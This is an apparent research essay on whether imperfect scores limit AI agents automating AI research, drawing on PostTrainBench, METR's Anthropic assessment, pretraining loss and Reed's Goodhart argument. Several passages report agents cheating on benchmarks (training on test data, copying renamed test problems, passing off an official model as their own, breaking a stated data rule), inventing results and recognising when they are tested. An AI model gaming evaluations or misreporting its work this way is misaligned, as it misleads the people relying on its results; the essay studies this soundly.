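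A lack of ideas was not the only obstacle for the agents Epoch AI tested. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and so did not need to come up with its method themselves. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and also failed to match the original result.

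The cause of the remaining shortfall is harder to identify. Since SDPO works, Fable 5.1's negative results must have been misleading. The model may have made a mistake in the code, which would be a limit of its ability. Or its test runs may have been too short or too few to show the benefit, which would be a limit of both compute and measurement. Giving the same agent the paper and ten times the computing time would help distinguish these explanations. InnovationEval also has only one target so far, SDPO, which could be unusually hard to reproduce.

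### Post-training a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests AI agents on a task that does not require them to invent anything. Each agent was given a small language model with no post-training, one benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one H100 graphics card. The agent could search the web, choose its own data and training method, and score its intermediate models. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

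The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had officially post-trained averaged 51.1%. The average gives each benchmark a weight of

1 / (official score − untrained score)

so the share of the overall gap that an agent closes equals the plain average of the shares it closes on the seven benchmarks. For Opus 4.6 this is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%. But the untrained models reached 18.1%, which is 24% of the gap, when the researchers simply put a few examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format. Much of what the agents achieved may therefore have been teaching the models to answer in the expected form.

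Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a software function with the right arguments, but only 12% on the AIME mathematics competition and 9% on creative writing. The writing test uses a model as judge, so its score is less dependable. AIME's answer key is as definite as BFCL's, so unclear scoring can't explain the difference between those two. Coarse scoring might explain part of it, because AIME has only 30 questions and a model at 5% gets one or two of them right, which gives an agent little information about whether its changes are helping.

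Agents sometimes beat the official versions of models on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent-trained SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. Google wanted a model that could do many things, while the agent could train for function calling alone, and Rank and colleagues point out that the result is a less general model. So the agent had enough ability and compute to optimise this one score, but the comparison doesn't show that it could have built the general model Google wanted.

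The 89% also needs some caution, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the answers to this benchmark. BFCL's public data includes a part labelled "train" that holds the test questions, and the agent frequently failed to notice. In 12 ten-hour runs on BFCL, the researchers found this contamination with three of the four base models. A language model checked every run for cheating and replaced the score of any run it flagged with the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check.

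Other agents cheated more knowingly. MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions from a science test into its training data ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied problems from a coding test and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of the model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it could not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, then did so hours later, perhaps because the rule had dropped out of its context.

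The checker flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, more than any other agent in that audit, and never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini scored 21.6%, close to Opus's 23.2%, so an agent didn't need to cheat to do well. The penalty lowered an agent's average when the checker detected cheating, but undetected cheating would have raised it.

### What limited PostTrainBench

The official versions took thousands of GPU hours, so it is unclear how much of their lead over the agents comes from ability and how much from compute. For this reason, the PostTrainBench (2026) leaderboard page describes them as "not directly comparable to agents." Comparisons between the agents are more useful.

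When both ran in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% and Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%. Qwen's score was no better than with no training, and many of its runs ended early without a usable model. Scores also depended on the program the model ran in. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own program and 7.7% in an open-source one, so a low score can partly reflect a poor match between the model and its tools.

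The ten-hour limit held back some agents but not others. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until time ran out. Several agents stopped after two or three hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour. An agent that leaves most of its time unused doesn't need more, though it might do better if it used the time it has. The leaderboard now includes runs in which a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early.

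Later scores are the best evidence that the agents' ability was a limit. Claude Opus 4.7 took first place in April. On 20 August, AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026), a third-party ranking, listed Kimi K3 first, with 36.6%. If that figure uses the original weights and baselines, the best agent's share of the gap rose from 36% to 67% in the six months after Opus 4.6 took the lead in February. The benchmarks and the limit of ten hours on one GPU had not changed, so the agents must have got better at using them, unless they got better at cheating without being caught. Nobody has varied the quality of the score in PostTrainBench, so it is unclear how much a more precise test would add.

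### Research without a score

In most research, no program can calculate how good the result is. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, studied such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how to control a chatbot's personality, and the other how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for its own use and further credits for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

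The reviewers rejected both agents' work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the early hypotheses were reasonable. The agents had also run hundreds of experiments without help, but they dropped their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could work and spent the remaining days defending that conclusion. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

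The agents received plenty of criticism. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about 15 rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It often raised the same objections as the human experts. For example, one expert wrote that a few failed signals could not show that no signal exists, and the AI reviewer had already made this point about the agent's six hand-designed statistics. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents were better at judging research than at improving it.

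This shows that feedback alone was not enough, but it doesn't rule out a measurement limit, because a list of faults doesn't measure a draft's overall quality. The AI reviewer mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and it gave the project about tables the same verdict, "Weak Reject", in ten successive rounds. An agent choosing between drafts would have learned as little from that as from a saturated benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the reviewer never had a good paper to judge, so it might reject everything. They think stricter verdicts might have prompted the agents to change course. Someone could separate the explanations by giving the same agent the human experts' grades during the run.

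The evidence comes from five runs on two questions: two pilots, the two main runs and a check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one question. The check reproduced most of the failures, although the agent ran out of money in just over two days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also disclosed that it is known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how it designed the study and interpreted the results. The team published the reviews and many of the logs, and two members say in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like future teams to include people who disagree with them. Experts quoted in Nature Portfolio's Chinese article on Huxiu, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), thought that a more constraining program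 around the model could fix some of the failures.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample but older models. Three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, and none was good enough for a leading conference. The researchers repeated the topics that needed GPUs on a much faster GPU and concluded that compute was not the bottleneck.

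They also tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the finished paper, as a possible score. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the weighted average for human submissions to another leading conference, ICLR. But it scored accepted human papers only slightly higher on average (5.59) than rejected ones (5.34). If scores in each group are normally distributed with the reported spread, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, the agents' average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The researchers also inspected the work themselves and found invented results in some papers.

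Both agents in the shadow evaluations used the same Stanford reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. The agents cited that recommendation in their final reports and gave too little weight to the harsher reviews, so they misused a measure that was already poor.

Choosing what to study may be a separate weakness. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that in November the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

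### Software that agents can test for themselves

Agents do far better on long projects when they can build their own way to score their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes experiments with two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance from a person and some reminders to continue, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was low quality, and one project had bugs and missing features but rivalled a large commercial product in some respects.

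An agent can write a set of tests, run them easily, see what fails and fix it. It still makes bad decisions, but the next round of tests exposes many of them, so few cause the work to fail. Several agents can also write tests independently to catch one another's mistakes. In the shadow evaluations, however, an agent that wrongly rejected a good hypothesis had no test that would later fail and reveal the mistake.

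Redwood Research also tried the same setup on an AI research task that was easy to verify but hard to improve, because people had already optimised it well. The agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue. Since both kinds of task could be checked easily and reliably, the difference is evidence of a limit in the agents' ability. Limited compute may also have contributed, because the agents wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

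A measurement limit may also lead to a later limit of the model. Redwood Research points out that when a task is easy to check, the agent can correct itself during the work, and AI companies can train models on such tasks beforehand. An agent may therefore have poor judgement in open-ended research partly because its developers had no good score for training that judgement. A better score for a single project would not immediately improve the judgement of today's agent, but training the next model on such a score might.

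### What the comparisons leave open

None of these studies tested a weaker and a stronger agent, each with both a poor and a good score. PostTrainBench would suit such an experiment. Half of each agent's runs could use a small sample of each benchmark to choose between versions of the model, and the other half could use a large sample, with the final test unchanged. Each existing study provides evidence for some limits but doesn't separate others from one another.

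| Study | Limit it identifies | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Ability to carry out an idea, since supplying the idea was not enough | Faulty implementation from too little compute for reliable experiments |
| Rank and colleagues | Ability of the agent and its surrounding program, since scores differ widely at the same budget | Ability from compute in the gap to the official models |
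| Kirgis and colleagues | Use of criticism, since the agents had received many of the experts' objections | Poor judgement from the lack of a score that could rank drafts |
| Redwood Research | Ideas, since progress was slow on a research task with good checks | A lack of ideas from slow experiments and a task with little room to improve |

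## What measured progress at AI companies shows

AI companies have selected models on benchmark scores for years, on a far larger scale than any published experiment. If flawed scores were limiting their progress, their records should show signs of it. If the flaws imposed a ceiling, progress would level off once the best models saturated the tests. If they slowed progress, gains would continue, but each would take more experiments and more work by agents. If they misdirected progress, benchmark scores would rise while measures that nobody optimises stayed flat.

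The records provide only a loose check on these predictions, because people still direct the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Those people can replace tests that stop working and drop results they don't believe, so a company might progress quickly while using scores that would stall a fully automated loop.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

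The published case for this doubling rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

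METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether flawed scores slow the company's research.

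Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered that figure more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that version.

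Growth at anything like this rate would be unlikely if Anthropic had already reached a ceiling. The company could still have offset a slowdown by adding enough agents. The growth could also be misdirected, because the index is built from benchmarks.

### Measuring acceleration with scores that the company optimises

If a company trains on tasks like those in its benchmarks and keeps the models that score best, those benchmarks will overstate its progress, but they may not overstate its acceleration. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year, with 10 points from real ability and 5 from tuning to the tests, and now rises by 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. If tuning still adds 5 points, ability is improving by 23.5 points a year. That is 2.35 times as fast as before, a larger speedup than the index shows. Ability would be improving no faster than before only if tuning now added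 18.5 points a year, nearly four times as much as it used to.

Tuning could have increased that much, because agents can do some of the data teams' work of turning a model's failures into new training tasks. AI help might therefore speed up both real research and tuning, and the index cannot separate the two.

In one of its checks, METR included models from all developers, and the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The second explanation would make Anthropic's data more trustworthy than the combined data, but METR could not determine which explanation was right.

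Measured progress also depends on which tests an index includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. Todd prefers Anthropic's index for judging whether AI can speed up AI research, because that research needs coding and agent skills. But companies can use automatic checks to train AI in these skills, so the index may miss slower progress in other areas.

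Epoch AI compared four capability measures with a straight-line trend from 2023 onward and found acceleration in three. The data fit best with separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Some past acceleration therefore came from a new kind of training, not from AI doing research. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs to October 2025 and includes part of that shift, so the shift probably doesn't explain all of the later doubling.

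### How much labour a doubling takes

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If m is the old growth rate of efficiency and c that of compute, and compute keeps growing as before, efficiency must now grow at

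2(m + c) − c = 2m + c

If both used to contribute equally, that is three times the old rate. Finding better methods also takes experiments, which need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that progress therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty gives a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises the guess to about ten times as much labour.

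Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Code counts are also weak evidence. In July, METR (2026) noted that the eightfold increase in merged lines of code reported by Anthropic is difficult to translate into research productivity.

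If Cotra is roughly right, ten times as much labour only doubles progress. A noisy score could account for some of the loss, since agents would spend time on changes that only looked good. But limited compute and harder ideas are enough to produce the doubling in the calculation, so the public figures can be explained without a measurement limit. They don't rule one out either, because Cotra started from the doubling and worked out how much labour it would take.

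### Pretraining loss

A better check would use a measure that is hard to raise by tuning. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one and published the company's record of it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their base models (models before post-training) by how well they predict text. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over the text)

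where p has the same meaning as in Karpathy's bits per byte, which measure the same thing in different units. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call L the log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured loss on held-out code from its own codebase and found about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Later models have scored below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) considers the record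 rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining still yields gains.

Loss is harder to game than a set of questions because of how it treats guesses. A model has to divide a total probability of one among all possible next tokens, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. On average

expected loss = (uncertainty in the text itself) + (KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's)

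The second part is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities are right. No answer format earns extra marks, and a confident bluff loses many marks when it is wrong. Keeping the code private also stops a model from memorising it, provided no copy gets into the training data.

A company could still lower the loss without a matching gain in the model's general ability by training on more code written by the same engineers or in the same style. This could happen unintentionally, since agents now write much of the code at these companies and later models may train on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

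The way a model splits text into tokens also affects the loss. OpenAI changed its tokeniser with GPT-4o, and its record may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser produces 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. That increase is larger than two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change could therefore have made the early improvement look too slow and the ratio of seven too large. But if the recent models all use the same tokeniser, the change could not have produced the fall since February 2026.

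The record's greatest weakness as a measure of ability is that it omits gains from post-training and from written reasoning, which does not lower a model's loss. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them, and OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time. A loop that selected changes only by loss would have had no basis for keeping the ones responsible. Loss is harder to cheat than a typical benchmark, but it covers only part of what matters.

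The fall in 2026 is hard to explain as benchmark tuning, but it doesn't prove that AI research agents caused it. OpenAI had apparently put most of its effort into post-training until then and may have returned to larger pretraining runs. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes disproportionately more compute. Working out how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger runs would require compute figures for each model.

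Small experiments show that loss can also work as a target for a loop. In the nanogpt speedrun (METR, 2026), contestants use eight H100 graphics cards to train a language model to a fixed loss on web text as fast as possible. By April 2026, AI agents were credited with four recent contributions. Muon, a method from the contest for updating a model's weights, has since helped train much larger models, including Kimi K2. A person contributed Muon, so its success is stronger evidence that loss is a good target than that agents can find useful improvements. The agents may also have seen relevant ideas in their training data.

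### Where OpenAI's agents succeed

If unreliable checking were the main obstacle for AI agents doing research, they should do best on tasks where they can easily see whether their work succeeded. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Monitoring does have clear signals, because the loss jumps or the machines stop when a run goes wrong. But serving code has good tests too, since an engineer can compare its output and speed with those of the old code. The more obvious difference between the two jobs is difficulty. An agent that watches a run mostly has to recognise familiar faults, while one that writes serving code has to change a large system without breaking it. Some faults in that system appear only under the load of many users, so the difficulty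 of checking may contribute to the gap, but it probably isn't the main cause.

People's willingness to step in may also affect the estimated success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the estimates refer to tasks completed without human help. A researcher has more reason to correct code that customers will use than a report on a training run. A fairer test would match tasks for length and familiarity, and give agents a reliable way to check their work on only half of them.

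In October, agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. For tasks half as long, they completed 46% in October and 23% in March. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 21% in October and 5% in March. They did better than that, perhaps because they notice and repair many of their mistakes. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may give agents only the long tasks that suit them.

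None of these rates measures how much research improved. In September OpenAI wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures, because research may have many bottlenecks. The agents also do a lot of work for each result. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. Use would rise if progress slowed, but it would also rise if the agents became worth using more.

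### Why progress is getting harder to measure

Saturation has not stopped AI progress, but it has repeatedly stopped evaluators from measuring it. METR's time horizon comes from a curve fitted to a model's successes and failures. With t as the time a task takes a skilled person, the curve can be written

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls with length and h is the horizon, the length at which success is 50%. A good estimate of h needs tasks on both sides of it. If a model completes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks. METR had nearly saturated its expanded set of tasks by February 2026, and in May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

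METR then built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, a set of tasks long enough to measure models with four times today's horizon would stay useful for about seven months. Each new task also takes longer to calibrate, because skilled people have to complete it to measure how long it takes.

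Longer horizons don't mean that a model can do all work of that length. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The software maintainers who rejected about half of the passing patches were also judging the whole result.

The November update also included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations matters most for a fully automated loop, which would have to replace its own saturated tests. EvalResearchBench had produced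 a similar result with a different method.

Models may also recognise when their behaviour is being tested. In work that appears in METR's notes, researchers had AI investigators examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake. A loop that selects for good behaviour could therefore favour models that recognise the test, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

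### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems solved in 2026 provide a check on AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. An open problem has no answer key to leak, and overfitting to solved problems can't prove a conjecture. In July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that mathematicians can verify it very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recorded that the disproof passed verification in Lean, a proof checker.

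Companies had trained and tested their models on mathematics for years using flawed tests, and the resulting ability carried over to problems that were not in any test, so misdirection cannot explain these results. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI observed groundbreaking results beginning with a model whose loss was about 0.76. In 2026, models therefore improved at both predicting text and solving open problems, neither of which depends on a set of test questions.

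The proofs are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check. A proof checker's scores are almost perfectly accurate and do not saturate, so even someone who thinks that bad scores limit AI would expect rapid progress here. People had also already stated the problems and decided that they mattered. The weaker results on METR's judgement tasks fit the view that bad scores limit AI, but they would also fit judgement generally improving later than technical skill. The proofs show that companies with people in charge turned imperfect tests into real mathematical ability, but they do not show that a fully automated loop produced the models that found them.

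## Whether progress on human tasks needs feedback from the real world

A proof checker can verify any proof immediately. Nobody has a comparable checker for running a company, winning an election or choosing the drone design that would help an army most. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI improvement loop confined to a data centre would therefore not become good at such tasks, even if it fully automated AI research. Its benchmark scores would keep rising and it would seem to approach superintelligence (ability beyond the best humans in every field), but most of the gains would not carry over to work outside the lab.

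His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and AI models are no exception.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulated data would not help either. Automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and people reveal many of their preferences only when they act in a real market.
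5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed makes an exception for coding, because programmers' work is itself written down. He also thinks superintelligence is possible and will eventually transform the world. He admits he would like his conclusion to be true and tells readers to discount it accordingly.

### Practice and transfer

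Reed's evidence for the first step is how uneven AI abilities are. Models outscored law graduates on the bar exam when they were still far from able to practise law. Companies also spend heavily on reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Mechanize, which builds them, describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure. If practice at one task improved most others, companies would have less reason to buy environments for individual skills. As of May 2026, Reed had seen no compelling evidence that this kind of training generalises broadly.

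The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and later found it was also good at predicting text and generating images. Developers likewise built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many fields.

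The transformer shows that a learning method can transfer, but each new use still needed its own data. Nobody built an image generator by training a transformer on translations, so this example does not refute Reed's second step. Reasoning models are better evidence that a skill can transfer, since working through a problem and checking each step is useful for almost any task. But developers trained the same models on many other tasks, so it is hard to say how much of their wider usefulness came from training on mathematics and code.

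In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that a small synthetic dataset from his own work, meant to teach a model to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could have reached it by optimising a score. A loop that measured only instruction-following would have kept the dataset without detecting its other benefits, and the dataset might never have been tried in a loop that measured only mathematics.

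Patel accepts that progress is uneven. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but can't edit his videos. He also says GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. Weak skills might then improve enough to matter even if they still lagged behind mathematics.

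The history from GPT-3 to GPT-6 can't show what an isolated loop would achieve, though. OpenAI released the intermediate models to the public, saw where they failed, and used what it learned to train their successors. Some of the broad improvement that Patel wants to extrapolate came from the real-world feedback that Reed considers essential.

### Data that nobody has recorded

Reed argues that for most work, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. He compares training on this material to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead. Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its present level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks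 most other tasks are now where coding would have been without the internet.

One answer is that models will learn to need less data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects their inefficiency with data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated. Reed replies that improving efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

But the amount of data is seldom zero. Companies keep emails, budgets, minutes and sales figures, even if they don't share them. If a skill takes 10,000 recorded cases to learn and an AI company can buy only 100, a hundredfold improvement in data efficiency would close the gap. Reed's reply works for a knife fight, one of his examples, but not for bookkeeping, and many jobs lie somewhere between them. He also argues that organisations with data on real economic activity have more bargaining power than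 they realise, which can be true only if useful records already exist.

Patel offers another answer, based on a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text generation. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers might be able to as well.

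Reed cites earlier work with a similar finding but draws the opposite conclusion. If past gains came from better data, he sees little reason to expect clever algorithms to make up for missing data. The two men mostly agree about the past but disagree about what the remaining tasks require. A filter selects from text that already exists, and a model generates synthetic text from what it has already learned. Neither process records how a particular competitor responds to a price cut. Researchers also need a score to tell good filters from bad ones, and they don't have a reliable score for many human tasks.

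### Whether a simulation can replace the task

Reed cites METR's comparison of automatic tests with maintainers' reviews to show that a loop can't judge its own progress without real results. The example only partly supports him, because METR exposed the problem without deploying any patches, and Cognition later built maintainers' standards into a benchmark. A few experts can therefore correct some faults that Reed would leave to customers and voters. But these corrections still require human judgement, so the example doesn't show that a fully automated loop could make them itself.

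Reed's more ambitious argument borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that markets bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. In Reed's view, information about what customers will want from a new product doesn't exist until they choose, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would lack it. He compares the problem to *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his plans are out of date within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

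Someone still wins each game without knowing in advance what the other players will do. An AI manager would likewise need to predict customers and competitors only somewhat better than rival managers do, and past sales, surveys and small trials help with that. Simulation can therefore still be useful, although Hayek's point limits how accurate it can be.

It also doesn't apply to every task. Whether a molecule binds to a protein, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Feedback from the real world is also a much weaker requirement than deployment throughout the economy. Curing Alzheimer's disease, one of Reed's examples, would require laboratory experiments and clinical trials, but researchers could run these without first deploying AI in schools and shops.

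AI might also build better tests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He distinguishes three kinds of work: tasks with a clear number to raise; normal science, which people can check reasonably well through experiments; and conceptual work, which they often have to judge by thinking about it. He suggests automating experimental research first, then using it to develop better ways to evaluate conceptual work. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation wherever poor evaluation blocks profitable automation. But he thinks a shortage of data or task-specific effort could still prevent success, even with capable models.

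A reader's reply on Interconnects suggests that an AI company could check whether a model's research idea later improved performance, and train the model on that result. The company could also train models to forecast the outcomes of training runs. A data centre can produce these results by itself, but it can't produce the results of management decisions. The agents in EvalResearchBench were not yet good at writing tests, and someone would still need results from some real companies to check that a new management test predicts success there.

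### Measuring the ability to learn

A model might not need to know how to do a job in advance if it could learn as quickly as a good new employee. An isolated loop would then have to improve only the general ability to learn. Patel thinks researchers can measure this ability by timing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity, or counting the open mathematical problems a model solves. He regards these as hard measures that would suit any kind of AI system.

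Patel was answering an objection from Cindy Wu, who had argued on the social network X that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work of building general AI. Reed argues that researchers need a varied set of real problems to choose between two learning algorithms, and he doubts that a secluded data centre would have one.

Video games partly answer this objection because they are numerous and varied, many keep score automatically, and researchers can hold back new ones for testing. But most games give quick feedback and let the player start again. An algorithm that masters an unfamiliar game in 50 attempts might rank first in the loop, but learning to run a company that way would mean bankrupting 49 companies first. The test using general relativity is a single question with a famous answer, so its designers could easily leak hints through their instructions, and a loop could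 not use it for long. Also, far less text survives from before 1700 than developers normally use to train a model.

Patel also counts the loss on held-out text as a measure of pretraining progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert agrees that agents will be good at lowering this loss, but notes a long-standing gap between models that look more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive.

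### Users as evaluators

More than a billion people use AI, and AI companies learn from their ratings, complaints and purchases. Reed could be right that broad ability depends on deployment but wrong about the delay, because much of the deployment has already happened. He notes that companies would also have to persuade customers to share the relevant data. But real-world feedback can be a flawed score too, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

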